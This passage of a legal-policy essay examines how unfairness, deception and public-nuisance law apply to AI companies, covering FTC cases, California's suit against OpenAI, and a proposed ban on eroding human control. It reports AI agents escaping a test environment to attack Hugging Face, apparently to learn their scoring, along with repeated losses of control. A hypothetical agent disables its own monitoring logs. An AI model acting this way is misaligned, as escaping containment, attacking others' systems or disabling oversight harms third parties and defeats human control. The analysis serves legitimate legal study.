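*Slaughter* does not apply to state agencies, because it rests on Article II, which creates the federal presidency. States organize their own executives. Most elect an attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor usually cannot fire the official who enforces the state's ban on unfair practices. Roberts explains in his opinion that most early states had weak governors who needed a council's consent to act, and that the framers of the federal Constitution chose a different model.

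The other rulings also have less force in the states. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so each state decides how far its judges should defer to its agencies. State constitutions have their own rules on delegation and juries, and some are stricter than the federal ones. But a state legislature that copies a broad federal term must still give fair notice, as Congress must.

The President cannot remove federal judges, so the meaning courts have given to "monopolize" does not depend on who wins an election. But the President does control the Justice Department, so he has a large say in which monopolization cases reach a judge. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can bring Sherman Act cases that the Department chooses not to bring. State officials change at different times and belong to different parties, so their enforcement is unlikely to reverse everywhere at once. But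 a company that operates nationally has to keep track of several interpretations of the same words.

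## Broad consumer laws applied to AI companies, 2023 to December 2026

Between 2012 and 2020 the drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores. The software compared customers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters and alerted employees when it found a match. Many of the matches were wrong. In less than a week, more than 130 stores received over 900 alerts for a single person's picture. Employees followed innocent customers around the store, accused them in front of relatives and sometimes called the police. They stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl.

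In December 2023 the FTC charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice over its use of facial recognition software. It alleged that the company had not tested the software's accuracy, had used blurry images, had barely trained its employees and had not tracked false matches. It also alleged that false matches were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. The order banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the photographs and any algorithms it had built from them.

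The unfairness test suited this case well. Customers suffered a concrete injury, they could not avoid it because Rite Aid had not told them about the system, and a false match benefited nobody. Other retailers could use the complaint as a rough list of precautions. But the order bound only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025.

### An order that lasted a year

The FTC had more trouble with Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. One of the assistant's dozens of features wrote customer reviews. A user could type a few words about a product and get a review full of details the user had not supplied. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive. Rytr agreed to stop selling any service for generating reviews, and the order became final that December.

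Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the complaint did not show that a Rytr review had deceived any consumer, and that people could use the feature honestly, for example to draft a review of something they had bought. Ferguson thought the majority was punishing a company for what its customers might do.

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July the White House published an AI plan in which it told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC reopened the Rytr order and set it aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened innovation without helping the public.

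The dissenters had a good point about injury, since the test requires harm that is at least likely. But single accounts generated tens of thousands of reviews, which is hard to explain as honest drafting. Because Rytr settled, no court decided which side was right. Lawyers who had relied on the 2024 complaint to advise clients had to change their advice a year later, although Congress had not amended the statute.

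Commissioners have agreed more easily about companies that lie about what their AI can do, which is a familiar kind of false advertising. All five supported the 2024 case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

### A proposed statement on accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deceptive practices applies to companies that market AI systems. The statement addresses a less familiar kind of deception, which the FTC calls the suppression of accuracy.

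Since 1983 the FTC has called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out an important fact can mislead them even if the company says nothing false. A company may therefore deceive users who expect the most accurate answer its system can give if it has adjusted the system, without telling them, to give a less accurate one for some other purpose. Under the proposal, the company can avoid this by disclosing the adjustment, because users who know about it have no false belief about it.

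The proposal also claims to displace some state laws. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". In the order, he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, saying it might force AI models to produce false results.

The disclosure route weakens this claim. Federal law ordinarily overrides a state law it does not expressly mention only if a company cannot obey both or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. If a state requires a company to adjust a hiring tool so that it does not disadvantage older applicants, the company can obey both laws by making the adjustment and telling employers about it.

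Guidance is also poorly suited to overriding state law because it is not law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement, in the preamble to a rule, that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits. This was partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without letting the states comment. The FTC did invite comments, but it would still have to persuade a judge that Section 5 itself overrides state law.

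Companies would also struggle to know what counts as accurate. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle is clearly inaccurate. It is much less clear whether a tool that ranks job applicants is accurate if it correctly predicts whom biased managers would have hired in the past. Someone has to decide what the tool should predict before anyone can measure its accuracy.

### The federal investigation

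The FTC may also use Section 5 against companies that develop the most advanced models. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

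A subpoena only demands information, and by early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. If it does, it will have to choose between two theories, deception and unfairness. In a deception case, it would compare what the companies promised about safety with what they did. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that unsafe testing injured consumers or was likely to, but most of the known victims so far are organizations whose computers AI agents broke into. The FTC has long counted small businesses as consumers, but it has less experience with victims that never dealt with the company.

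### The attack on Hugging Face

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco without waiting for the federal investigation. The suit was over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July. An agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer to complete a task, rather than just answering questions.

The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment. They reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got into its servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its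 AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board, and about 700 of them later took some 17,600 hostile actions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack independently and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack, so the state's case depends on what the company did beforehand.

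California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them off or removes them for some experiments. It had told the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring required by its own published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

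Bonta describes the July attack as part of a pattern. He alleges that OpenAI agents also broke into a foreign government's health databases, and that swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it cannot find out how serious those incidents were because OpenAI has refused to provide details and has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

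OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by early December.

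### What the state wants from the court

California's complaint relies on two laws, neither of which mentions AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a much older provision of the Civil Code lets public officials have a public nuisance stopped. Although OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal bill on AI, it was still before Congress when Bonta sued (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

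The state wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and an order to end the alleged nuisance. It also wants the company to give up profits from the practices at issue, and each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint's title lists only penalties, abatement, an injunction and other equitable relief, though Barmann writes that the suit also seeks monetary damages.

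The penalty for one violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the total depends heavily on what a judge counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, as separate violations. If a judge counted each of the agents' 17,600 hostile actions, the maximum would be $44 million for each defendant. A judge could just as well treat the attack as a single violation, or count the misleading statements instead. Unlike the FTC under Section 5, California can normally collect penalties for a first violation.

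A judge, not a jury, would decide whether OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that companies have no right to a jury in these cases, even when the government seeks penalties, partly because it thought judges were better placed to develop such a broad standard. The federal jury right that helped Jarkesy does not apply in state courts. The judge should explain the decision in a written opinion that other companies can learn from.

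### Three meanings of "unfair"

A business practice violates California's Unfair Competition Law if it is any one of "unlawful," "unfair" or "fraudulent." An "unlawful" practice violates some other law. A "fraudulent" practice is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant to deceive anyone. A practice can be "unfair" without being unlawful or fraudulent. California courts have said for decades that the legislature used broad language to deal with "innumerable new schemes" that people would invent.

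The California Supreme Court tried to narrow the word "unfair" in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which phone dealers complained that a cellular company was selling phones below cost to win subscribers. The court found the existing definitions "too amorphous" to guide judges and businesses. It held that when a company sues a competitor, "unfair" means conduct that threatens to violate an antitrust law, violates the spirit of one, or otherwise significantly harms competition. The court set no test for other kinds of cases, and the appeals courts have since used three different ones.

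| Test | What the judge asks | How it might apply to OpenAI's testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing | Does the harm to the victims outweigh the usefulness of the conduct? | The judge would compare the attacks with the value of testing models without their usual safeguards |
| Tethering | Does the conduct offend a public policy found in a particular statute, regulation or constitutional provision? | The state could rely on the policy behind computer crime laws |
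| Federal | Does the conduct meet the three conditions of the FTC's unfairness test? | Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the attack, but OpenAI could deny that it was a consumer |

Some courts that use the balancing test also ask whether a practice is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous". The FTC dropped that phrase in 1980, but the states that had borrowed it kept it, so a company prepared for the three conditions in 45(n) can still face the older, looser standard in a California court.

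The tethering test gives the best warning because the company can look up the policy. It also connects the state's case to conduct that legislatures have already condemned, since breaking into someone else's computer is a crime under California and federal law. But those statutes generally require a person to act knowingly, and no court has settled whether a company knowingly breaks into a computer when its agents do so against its wishes. Treating the attack as "unfair" would let the state avoid that question. A judge might see that as the proper use of a broad word, or as a way around a limit the legislature deliberately put in the criminal law.

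OpenAI might also point to SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report "critical safety incidents". As enacted, it counts a loss of control over a model as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that only damages or exposes data might not qualify, much as McBoyle's airplane fell outside a detailed definition of "vehicle". OpenAI could argue that the legislature considered loss of control and chose to regulate only the worst cases.

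*Cel-Tech* makes this argument difficult because it gives companies a safe harbor from the Unfair Competition Law only if another law clearly permits their conduct or bars the lawsuit. SB 53 does not require an AI developer to report every attack by its agents on other companies, but that does not mean it permits the developer to let them attack. Wyndham lost a similar argument about specific data security laws.

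### Nuisance without a neighborhood

California has defined a nuisance in roughly the same words since 1872. It is anything that is "injurious to health", offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Typical examples are a factory that fouls the air and a building where people sell drugs.

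Courts have limited what counts as a public nuisance. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld an injunction against gang members who had taken over a small San Jose neighborhood. It said the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable, judged by how a normal member of the community would react. The injunction forbade them to "annoy" residents, among other things, and the court held that this was clear enough in context.

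California courts have also applied nuisance law to companies whose conduct was far removed from the harm. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, or had inherited responsibility from companies that did. The promotions took place long before the federal government banned the paint in homes in 1978. The court required proof that the companies had promoted the paint for a use they knew was hazardous to children, not merely that they had sold it. The companies later settled for $305 million.

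OpenAI was closer to the harm than the paint makers were, because it ran the tests itself and no customer made an independent decision in between. The state will meet something like the knowledge requirement in *ConAgra* if it can prove that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and removed their safeguards anyway. It will have more trouble identifying a nuisance that still exists, because the attack on Hugging Face was over in days, while lead paint stays on a wall until someone removes it. Bonta therefore treats the continuing tests as the nuisance, since they might lead to another attack, and the target could be almost anything with an internet connection.

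That theory could expand quickly, because most dangerous businesses create some risk for many strangers. Bonta's own summary of the law also has no obvious limit. Barmann quotes him as saying that people must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product and warned that businesses could otherwise face almost unlimited liability. The California court could draw a better limit from *ConAgra* by insisting on proof of what OpenAI knew about its own tests.

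### What a notice defense would have to show

OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint, but it could argue that neither law gave it fair notice. It would probably have to base that argument on the facts of its own case, since California courts have enforced both laws for generations. If the judge followed the reasoning in *Wyndham*, OpenAI would have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen, before July 2026, that a court might rule against the way it tested its models.

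The company could reasonably defend the design of the tests. No regulation specified how to seal a testing environment or how closely to watch an experimental model. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards, because they cannot measure its capabilities if it refuses the tasks. Other leading companies apparently had the same problem. In the Rytr case, the FTC had said only months earlier that a technology should not be condemned just because somebody might misuse it.

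But Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Other labs' difficulties would not necessarily excuse OpenAI either. They are better evidence that the problem was hard than that nobody could have known about it. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that the owners of two tugboats were negligent for not carrying working radios, even though few tugboats did, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged".

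The state's strongest evidence on notice comes from OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had written down the monitoring it thought necessary. If that is true, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that it could not have guessed what reasonable care involved. Using a company's own policy this way may lead the next company to write a vaguer one, but that risk is smaller in California than elsewhere because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework.

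The timing of the incidents would matter too. The Third Circuit thought Wyndham's notice was clearest after the second attack on its systems. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's defense would be weaker for each incident that followed one it already knew about. To apply that reasoning, a judge would need to know the dates and details of the 80 or more losses of control, so the dispute over the subpoenas could affect the outcome.

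The deception claim raises little problem of notice, because OpenAI knew what it had said about its safeguards and was in the best position to know whether those statements were true. That claim could succeed even if the judge finds "unfair" and "nuisance" too vague to apply to AI testing.

Even if the state won, an order to test models with "adequate" safeguards would be as hard to enforce as the order in LabMD, though the Eleventh Circuit's decision in that case does not bind a California judge. A more detailed order might require monitoring of every test run, limits on internet access and prompt reports of any escape.

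### Florida and the other plaintiffs

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, on June 1, 2026, over harm to ChatGPT users. The state's attorney general alleges that the company exposed children to danger while assuring families that the chatbot was safe. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its ten counts include negligence, fraud, public nuisance and a violation of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

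Florida's penalties are higher than California's, at up to $10,000 per violation, but they apply only to willful violations. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This gives companies some of the protection of a scienter requirement, though "should have known" is a weak version of one. Florida's statute also requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. If the FTC finalizes its statement on accuracy, the statement could therefore influence a state law that companies thought was separate.

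Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mostly over its statements that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and large identical passages but filed separately, so courts in nine states, including Florida, may consider many of the same claims at the same time. Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents. The courts could easily disagree about what counts as unfair. If they did, OpenAI would have to satisfy the strictest of them everywhere or run different versions of ChatGPT in different states.

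Private groups are also using California's law. In late September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. The nonprofits cite several incidents besides the July attack, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

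The nonprofits want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They must first show that they can sue, because in 2004 voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to respond to a threat. A trial judge may still hesitate to use the word "unfair" to decide whether five of the world's largest AI developers can continue their main business. Justice Scalia's warning in *Trinko* about courts acting as planners would apply much more strongly here.

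### An honest seller and a willing customer

The defendants in all these cases allegedly deceived someone, tested something dangerous or hurt people who had not agreed to the risk. Much AI conduct that erodes control involves none of these. In the earlier example of the legislator who relies on an AI assistant to choose and draft bills, the assistant could work well and the company that sells it could describe it accurately, while most of the legislature came to depend on it.

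The legislators have not been deceived, and as customers they have probably benefited. The voters, who bought nothing, lose influence. A judge applying the FTC's three conditions would probably find that injury too speculative. Under California's tethering test, the state would need a specific law whose policy the sale violates, and a general belief that people should govern themselves would probably be too abstract.

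Public nuisance comes closest to covering a gradual shift in who actually decides the content of legislation, because it concerns harm to a community and courts have long applied it where many small sources of pollution add up to a serious problem. But an injured community can normally show a tangible harm, such as foul water or poisoned children, and this shift does not interfere with anyone's health or property. California also exempts anything done under the express authority of a statute, so a legislature that authorized the AI assistant by law would have a defense.

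Deception law can still protect some of the information people need to stay in control. If the company claimed that a lawyer checked every draft when nobody did, the FTC or a state could act on familiar principles, and legislators might then decide to check the drafts themselves. But a company that openly advertises that no human reviews its system's work has not deceived anyone.

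## Could a ban on eroding human control be filled in the same way?

Much of the AI conduct that erodes human control would fall outside existing consumer laws, so a legislature that wanted to forbid it would need new statutory language. Legislators have so far written mostly about a more sudden event, the "loss of control" of an AI model. The phrase appears in two state statutes and two federal bills, and only one of the four defines it.

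### What counts as loss of control

California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring also counts if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

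The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same definitions, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither state's law would count the slow transfer of decisions from a legislature to its software as a catastrophic risk, however far it went, because it would involve no single incident and probably injure nobody.

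The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that Congress has not passed, does define the phrase. Its definition has seven alternatives. An AI system is out of control if, for example, it changes its safety constraints without authorization or subverts a shutdown mechanism. But it is also out of control if it merely behaves contrary to an instruction, which would cover a chatbot that writes two paragraphs when its operator asked for one.

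The senators' bill requires developers to take part in federal testing, and it uses that definition to identify what the testers should look for. The definition would be hopeless as a prohibition, but the bill doesn't use it as one. The fine of at least $1 million a day is for refusing to take part, or for releasing a system anyway. The bill also treats "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse incident. That is the closest any phrase in the four texts comes to the gradual harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though the word "and" suggests that all three would have to erode together.

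The most recent of the four is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026 with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill drops the requirement of death or injury, so a developer would very probably have had to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

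| Law or bill | When loss of control counts | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (enacted 2025) | When it causes death or bodily injury; no definition | The developer reports it to the state within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | When it causes death or bodily injury; no definition | The developer reports it to the state within 72 hours |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | When the system meets any of seven descriptions | Federal testers measure how likely it is |
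| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Always; no definition | The developer reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |

Legislators could use these loose terms because a loss of control triggers only a report or a test. A company can be penalized for not reporting, but when in doubt it can report anyway. A company unsure whether a law prohibits its product has no equally easy way to avoid breaking that law.

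### A sample clause

A prohibition modeled on the unfairness test in 45(n) might read as follows. It is only an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it.

> No person may develop, deploy or use an AI system in a way that erodes human control. Conduct erodes human control only if:
>
> 1. it causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee, correct or reverse public decisions;
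> 2. the people affected cannot reasonably avoid that reduction themselves; and
> 3. benefits to the public do not outweigh it.

The first condition is useful because "oversee, correct or reverse" describes things people can or cannot do. A judge can find out whether officials were able to see why a system refused an application and whether anyone could undo the refusal. But a "reduction" needs a baseline. A company can check how much control people had before the system arrived. If the baseline is instead how much control people would have in a healthy democracy, the company has to estimate something in an imaginary world, as International Harvester did. A careful drafter would therefore specify the earlier practice as the baseline.

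The second condition works differently for citizens than for customers. Orkin's customers could in principle have hired another exterminator, but someone applying for a disability benefit cannot choose another government agency to decide the claim. A company might answer that voters can avoid the harm by electing people who will remove the system. That is a fair argument if voters know about the system and officials can still switch it off, but not if the system hides what it does or nobody remembers how to do the work without it.

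The third condition is the most troubling because it lets a company defend a loss of control by showing that it saved money. Judges already struggle to compare harms and benefits measured in different units. Here they would also have to decide how much self-government a community may give up for faster service, which many people would say should be decided by the community.

### Three cases

Suppose that a first violation of this clause could lead to an injunction, a large civil penalty or prison. The requirement of fair notice would limit prison most and an injunction least, because an injunction governs future conduct.

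**An agent that disables monitoring.** A state agency uses an AI agent to process applications for disability benefits. The logging software slows the agent down, so the agent turns it off, and for two months officials cannot find out why the agent refused anyone. The supplier never told the agent to do this but had seen it turn off logs during testing.

The reduction in oversight is clear, applicants could not avoid it, and a little extra speed hardly outweighs it. The text therefore supports an injunction, and a court could write a precise one that forbids the agent to change its own logs. A civil penalty would probably be fair too, because this supplier had a warning of its own, as Wyndham did after the second attack. Until guidance or published complaints described the problem, a penalty would be less fair to a supplier whose agent had never done this. Prison would not be fair under the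 text alone, because nobody decided to turn off the logs and the clause requires no particular state of mind.

If the same agent disabled monitoring inside its developer's laboratory, the clause would not apply, because the developer's experiments are not public decisions. So the clause would not cover most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026.

A city's charter requires the council to vote on any contract above $1 million. The city's purchasing system, told to buy quickly, splits a $3 million order into four contracts, each below the limit, and approves them automatically without a vote. The council finds out from the annual accounts.

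Officials have the strongest notice here because another law already specifies who must decide. They have long known that they may not split purchases to stay under a limit. An injunction and a civil penalty would be fair from the first day. Prison could be fair for an official who set up the system to avoid the vote, if Congress added that purpose to the clause. Such an official would be intentionally defeating a requirement that was already specific. The Supreme Court saved the civil rights law in *Screws* by reading it in a similar way. Guidance would add little, but appellate rulings would help with closer cases, such as four purchases that really were separate.

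The third condition makes this otherwise clear case less certain, because the city could argue that skipping the vote saved money. But a legislature that requires a vote has presumably already decided that the vote is worth its cost, and a court should not have to decide that again.

An insurer lets an AI system decide health claims. Anyone whose claim it denies can ask an employee to review the decision, and the employee can overturn it.

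From the text alone, the insurer could reasonably think the clause did not apply to it. A claim under a private policy is probably not a "public decision", and the insurer kept a human reviewer. Guidance might say that claims under public health programs are covered, and that a review counts only if the reviewer has enough time and authority. After *Loper Bright*, a judge could disagree with the agency about what "public" means unless Congress had expressly let the agency define it. The guidance would protect insurers more than it would threaten them, because under *FCC v. Fox* the agency could not easily punish a company for relying on it.

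Suppose an appeals court later held that reviewers who spend ten seconds on a file and never change the result are not reviewing it. Insurers that did the same could then expect to lose, but one whose reviewers spent three minutes still wouldn't know whether that was enough. California will soon face this question with a law that bars employers from leaving firing and discipline to AI alone, which Lau, Frame and colleagues describe in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Naming those decisions makes the law clearer, but someone still has to determine how carelessly a manager can approve a dismissal before it counts as a decision made by AI "alone".

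No court has considered such a clause, so the table below contains predictions. It assumes that any guidance or ruling comes before the conduct and concerns similar facts.

| Case | Text alone | After guidance and consent decrees | After appellate rulings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent disables monitoring | Injunction; civil penalty if the company had its own warning | Injunction and civil penalty | Injunction and civil penalty; prison for someone who knowingly allowed it, if the statute requires knowledge |
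| System bypasses a required vote | Injunction and civil penalty; prison only if the statute requires intent to avoid the vote | The same, with somewhat better notice | The same, including in some closer cases |
| Claims handling with human review | None | Perhaps an injunction if the review is a sham and the program is public | Injunction and civil penalty for a similar sham; prison still doubtful |

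Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a different case, in which many institutions gradually come to depend on AI. If a thousand legislators each use a good drafting assistant, no single sale substantially reduces anyone's control, and the benefits of each sale probably outweigh its small share of the harm. The law could count everyone's conduct together, but a company would then have to know what all the others were doing, as Commissioner Wilson complained about the FTC's 2022 competition statement. A ban on individual companies' conduct is therefore poorly suited to the gradual version of the problem. Congress could more sensibly limit what institutions may hand over to AI, for example by requiring a legislature to keep enough staff to draft and check bills without it.

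### How long companies would wait

| Broad term | Period | Years | What was still unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Restraint of trade" and "monopolize" | From the Sherman Act (1890) to the rule of reason (1911) | 21 | Which business methods were "normal" |
| "Unfair" practices | From the Wheeler-Lea amendment (1938) to the FTC's policy statement (1980) | 42 | Whether the FTC would keep to its statement |
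| "Unfair" data security | From the BJ's case (2005) to the *Wyndham* appeal (2015) | 10 | Whether Wyndham's own security was unfair |

These periods make the courts look slower than they were. For the first 26 of the 42 years, the FTC did not try to explain what "unfair" covered apart from "deceptive". In data security, seven of the ten years passed before the FTC sued a company that contested the case in court, and the appeals court ruled three years later. The term took so long to fill in partly because nobody used or contested it.

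That is less likely with AI, since California sued OpenAI only four months after the attack on Hugging Face. But litigation is slow. LabMD won on appeal five years after the FTC's complaint, and no appeals court has ruled on the Justice Department's search case against Google, which was filed more than six years ago. If Congress passed the sample clause in 2027 and the government brought a case that year, an appellate ruling might come in 2030 at the pace of *Wyndham*, or after 2033 at the pace of the Google case.

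AI can make a statute outdated much faster than that. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and less than ten months later OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that the law's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover. A ruling in 2030 about an agent built in 2027 would concern a system that few people still used. The ruling could still be useful if the judges explained it in terms of what officials could no longer see or undo. Judge Mehta could apply the *Microsoft* steps to search defaults more than twenty years later because those steps concern competition rather than Windows.

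Agencies can speed up the process with early guidance and rules, but they would lack the decades of cases that the FTC could draw on in 1980. An agency that had to define the erosion of human control within a year would rely mostly on incident reports and theory.

### Few precedents and few defendants

Judges interpreting "restraint of trade" could consult earlier court decisions on the term. No comparable body of decisions exists on eroding human control. In September 2026, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, but their shared use of the word "control" does not give it a legal definition.

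Defenders of a broad clause could reply that "monopolize" had no history as an offense either, and courts managed to apply it, though this is not very reassuring given what happened to Alcoa. A better reply is that existing laws already govern who must make a decision. City charters require votes, and administrative law has rules about officials who decide cases. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), for example, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", so an official may not decide a case without considering the evidence. That rule would be a natural starting point for judging whether human review is real. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not probe how an official had reached a decision, so courts applying the clause would need other evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change a result.

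A common law also needs a supply of cases. The FTC found plenty of data security cases among all kinds of businesses. Franklin says the FRONTIER Act would cover only a "handful of companies". A ban that also applied to those who use AI systems would produce more cases, though mostly about hospitals, insurers and city governments rather than the most advanced models.

There are more incidents than defendants, and the reports that developers must file could teach other companies what goes wrong, but the laws as written prevent most of this. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and has the state publish only anonymous, aggregated information, starting in January 2027. New York will do the same from 2028. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could help an attacker, but companies learn little from aggregated information. Officials could publish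 a short account of each type of incident, without names or exploitable details, and say whether they thought the developer's precautions were adequate.

### Harm that may be permanent

Courts and agencies have often learned what a broad term should mean from cases that went badly. That is tolerable when the mistakes are small, as with Orkin's overcharges. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose influence permanently, courts might be unable to correct any violation after the first clear one.

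The clause partly answers this objection by covering conduct that is "likely" to reduce control, so the government would not have to wait for the harm. A court could also order a company to stop temporarily while considering the case. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI itself paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, so such an order would be less drastic than it sounds. But a judge will ask for evidence that a permanent loss is likely, and when control erodes gradually, that evidence is weakest early on, when an order would do the most good.

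A detailed statute doesn't always solve this problem either. SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control only after someone dies or is hurt. The objection is still a strong reason not to rely on a broad ban alone. If losing the ability to shut a system down could be irreversible, a law should require that ability in advance and in specific terms.

### Injury to the public

In a typical unfairness case, the injured person bought a product or otherwise dealt with the company. When a purchasing system bypasses a city council, the injured people are the residents, and each has lost a tiny share of influence over one decision. A resident who sued would have trouble showing the personal injury that federal courts require. The government could still enforce the ban, since governments regularly punish harms to the public at large, such as bribery and election fraud, without an individual victim.

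The harder problem is describing the injury. The closest precedent is the "honest services" law, which also protects the public's interest in how officials make decisions. The Supreme Court limited that law to bribes and kickbacks in *Skilling*. A "substantial reduction in people's ability to oversee" public decisions is somewhat more concrete than "honest services", because it refers to things like records and votes. But a court worried about criminal penalties might similarly limit it to a core, perhaps disabling required oversight and bypassing required decisions. The ban would then survive, but it would cover little beyond the first two cases above.

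### A government with an interest in the outcome

A government enforcing a ban on eroding human control would decide when AI systems go too far, and it has a stake in those decisions. Some of these systems would let it act with fewer officials who might refuse an order, or with less need for public cooperation. The FTC had no such stake in how Orkin priced termite contracts.

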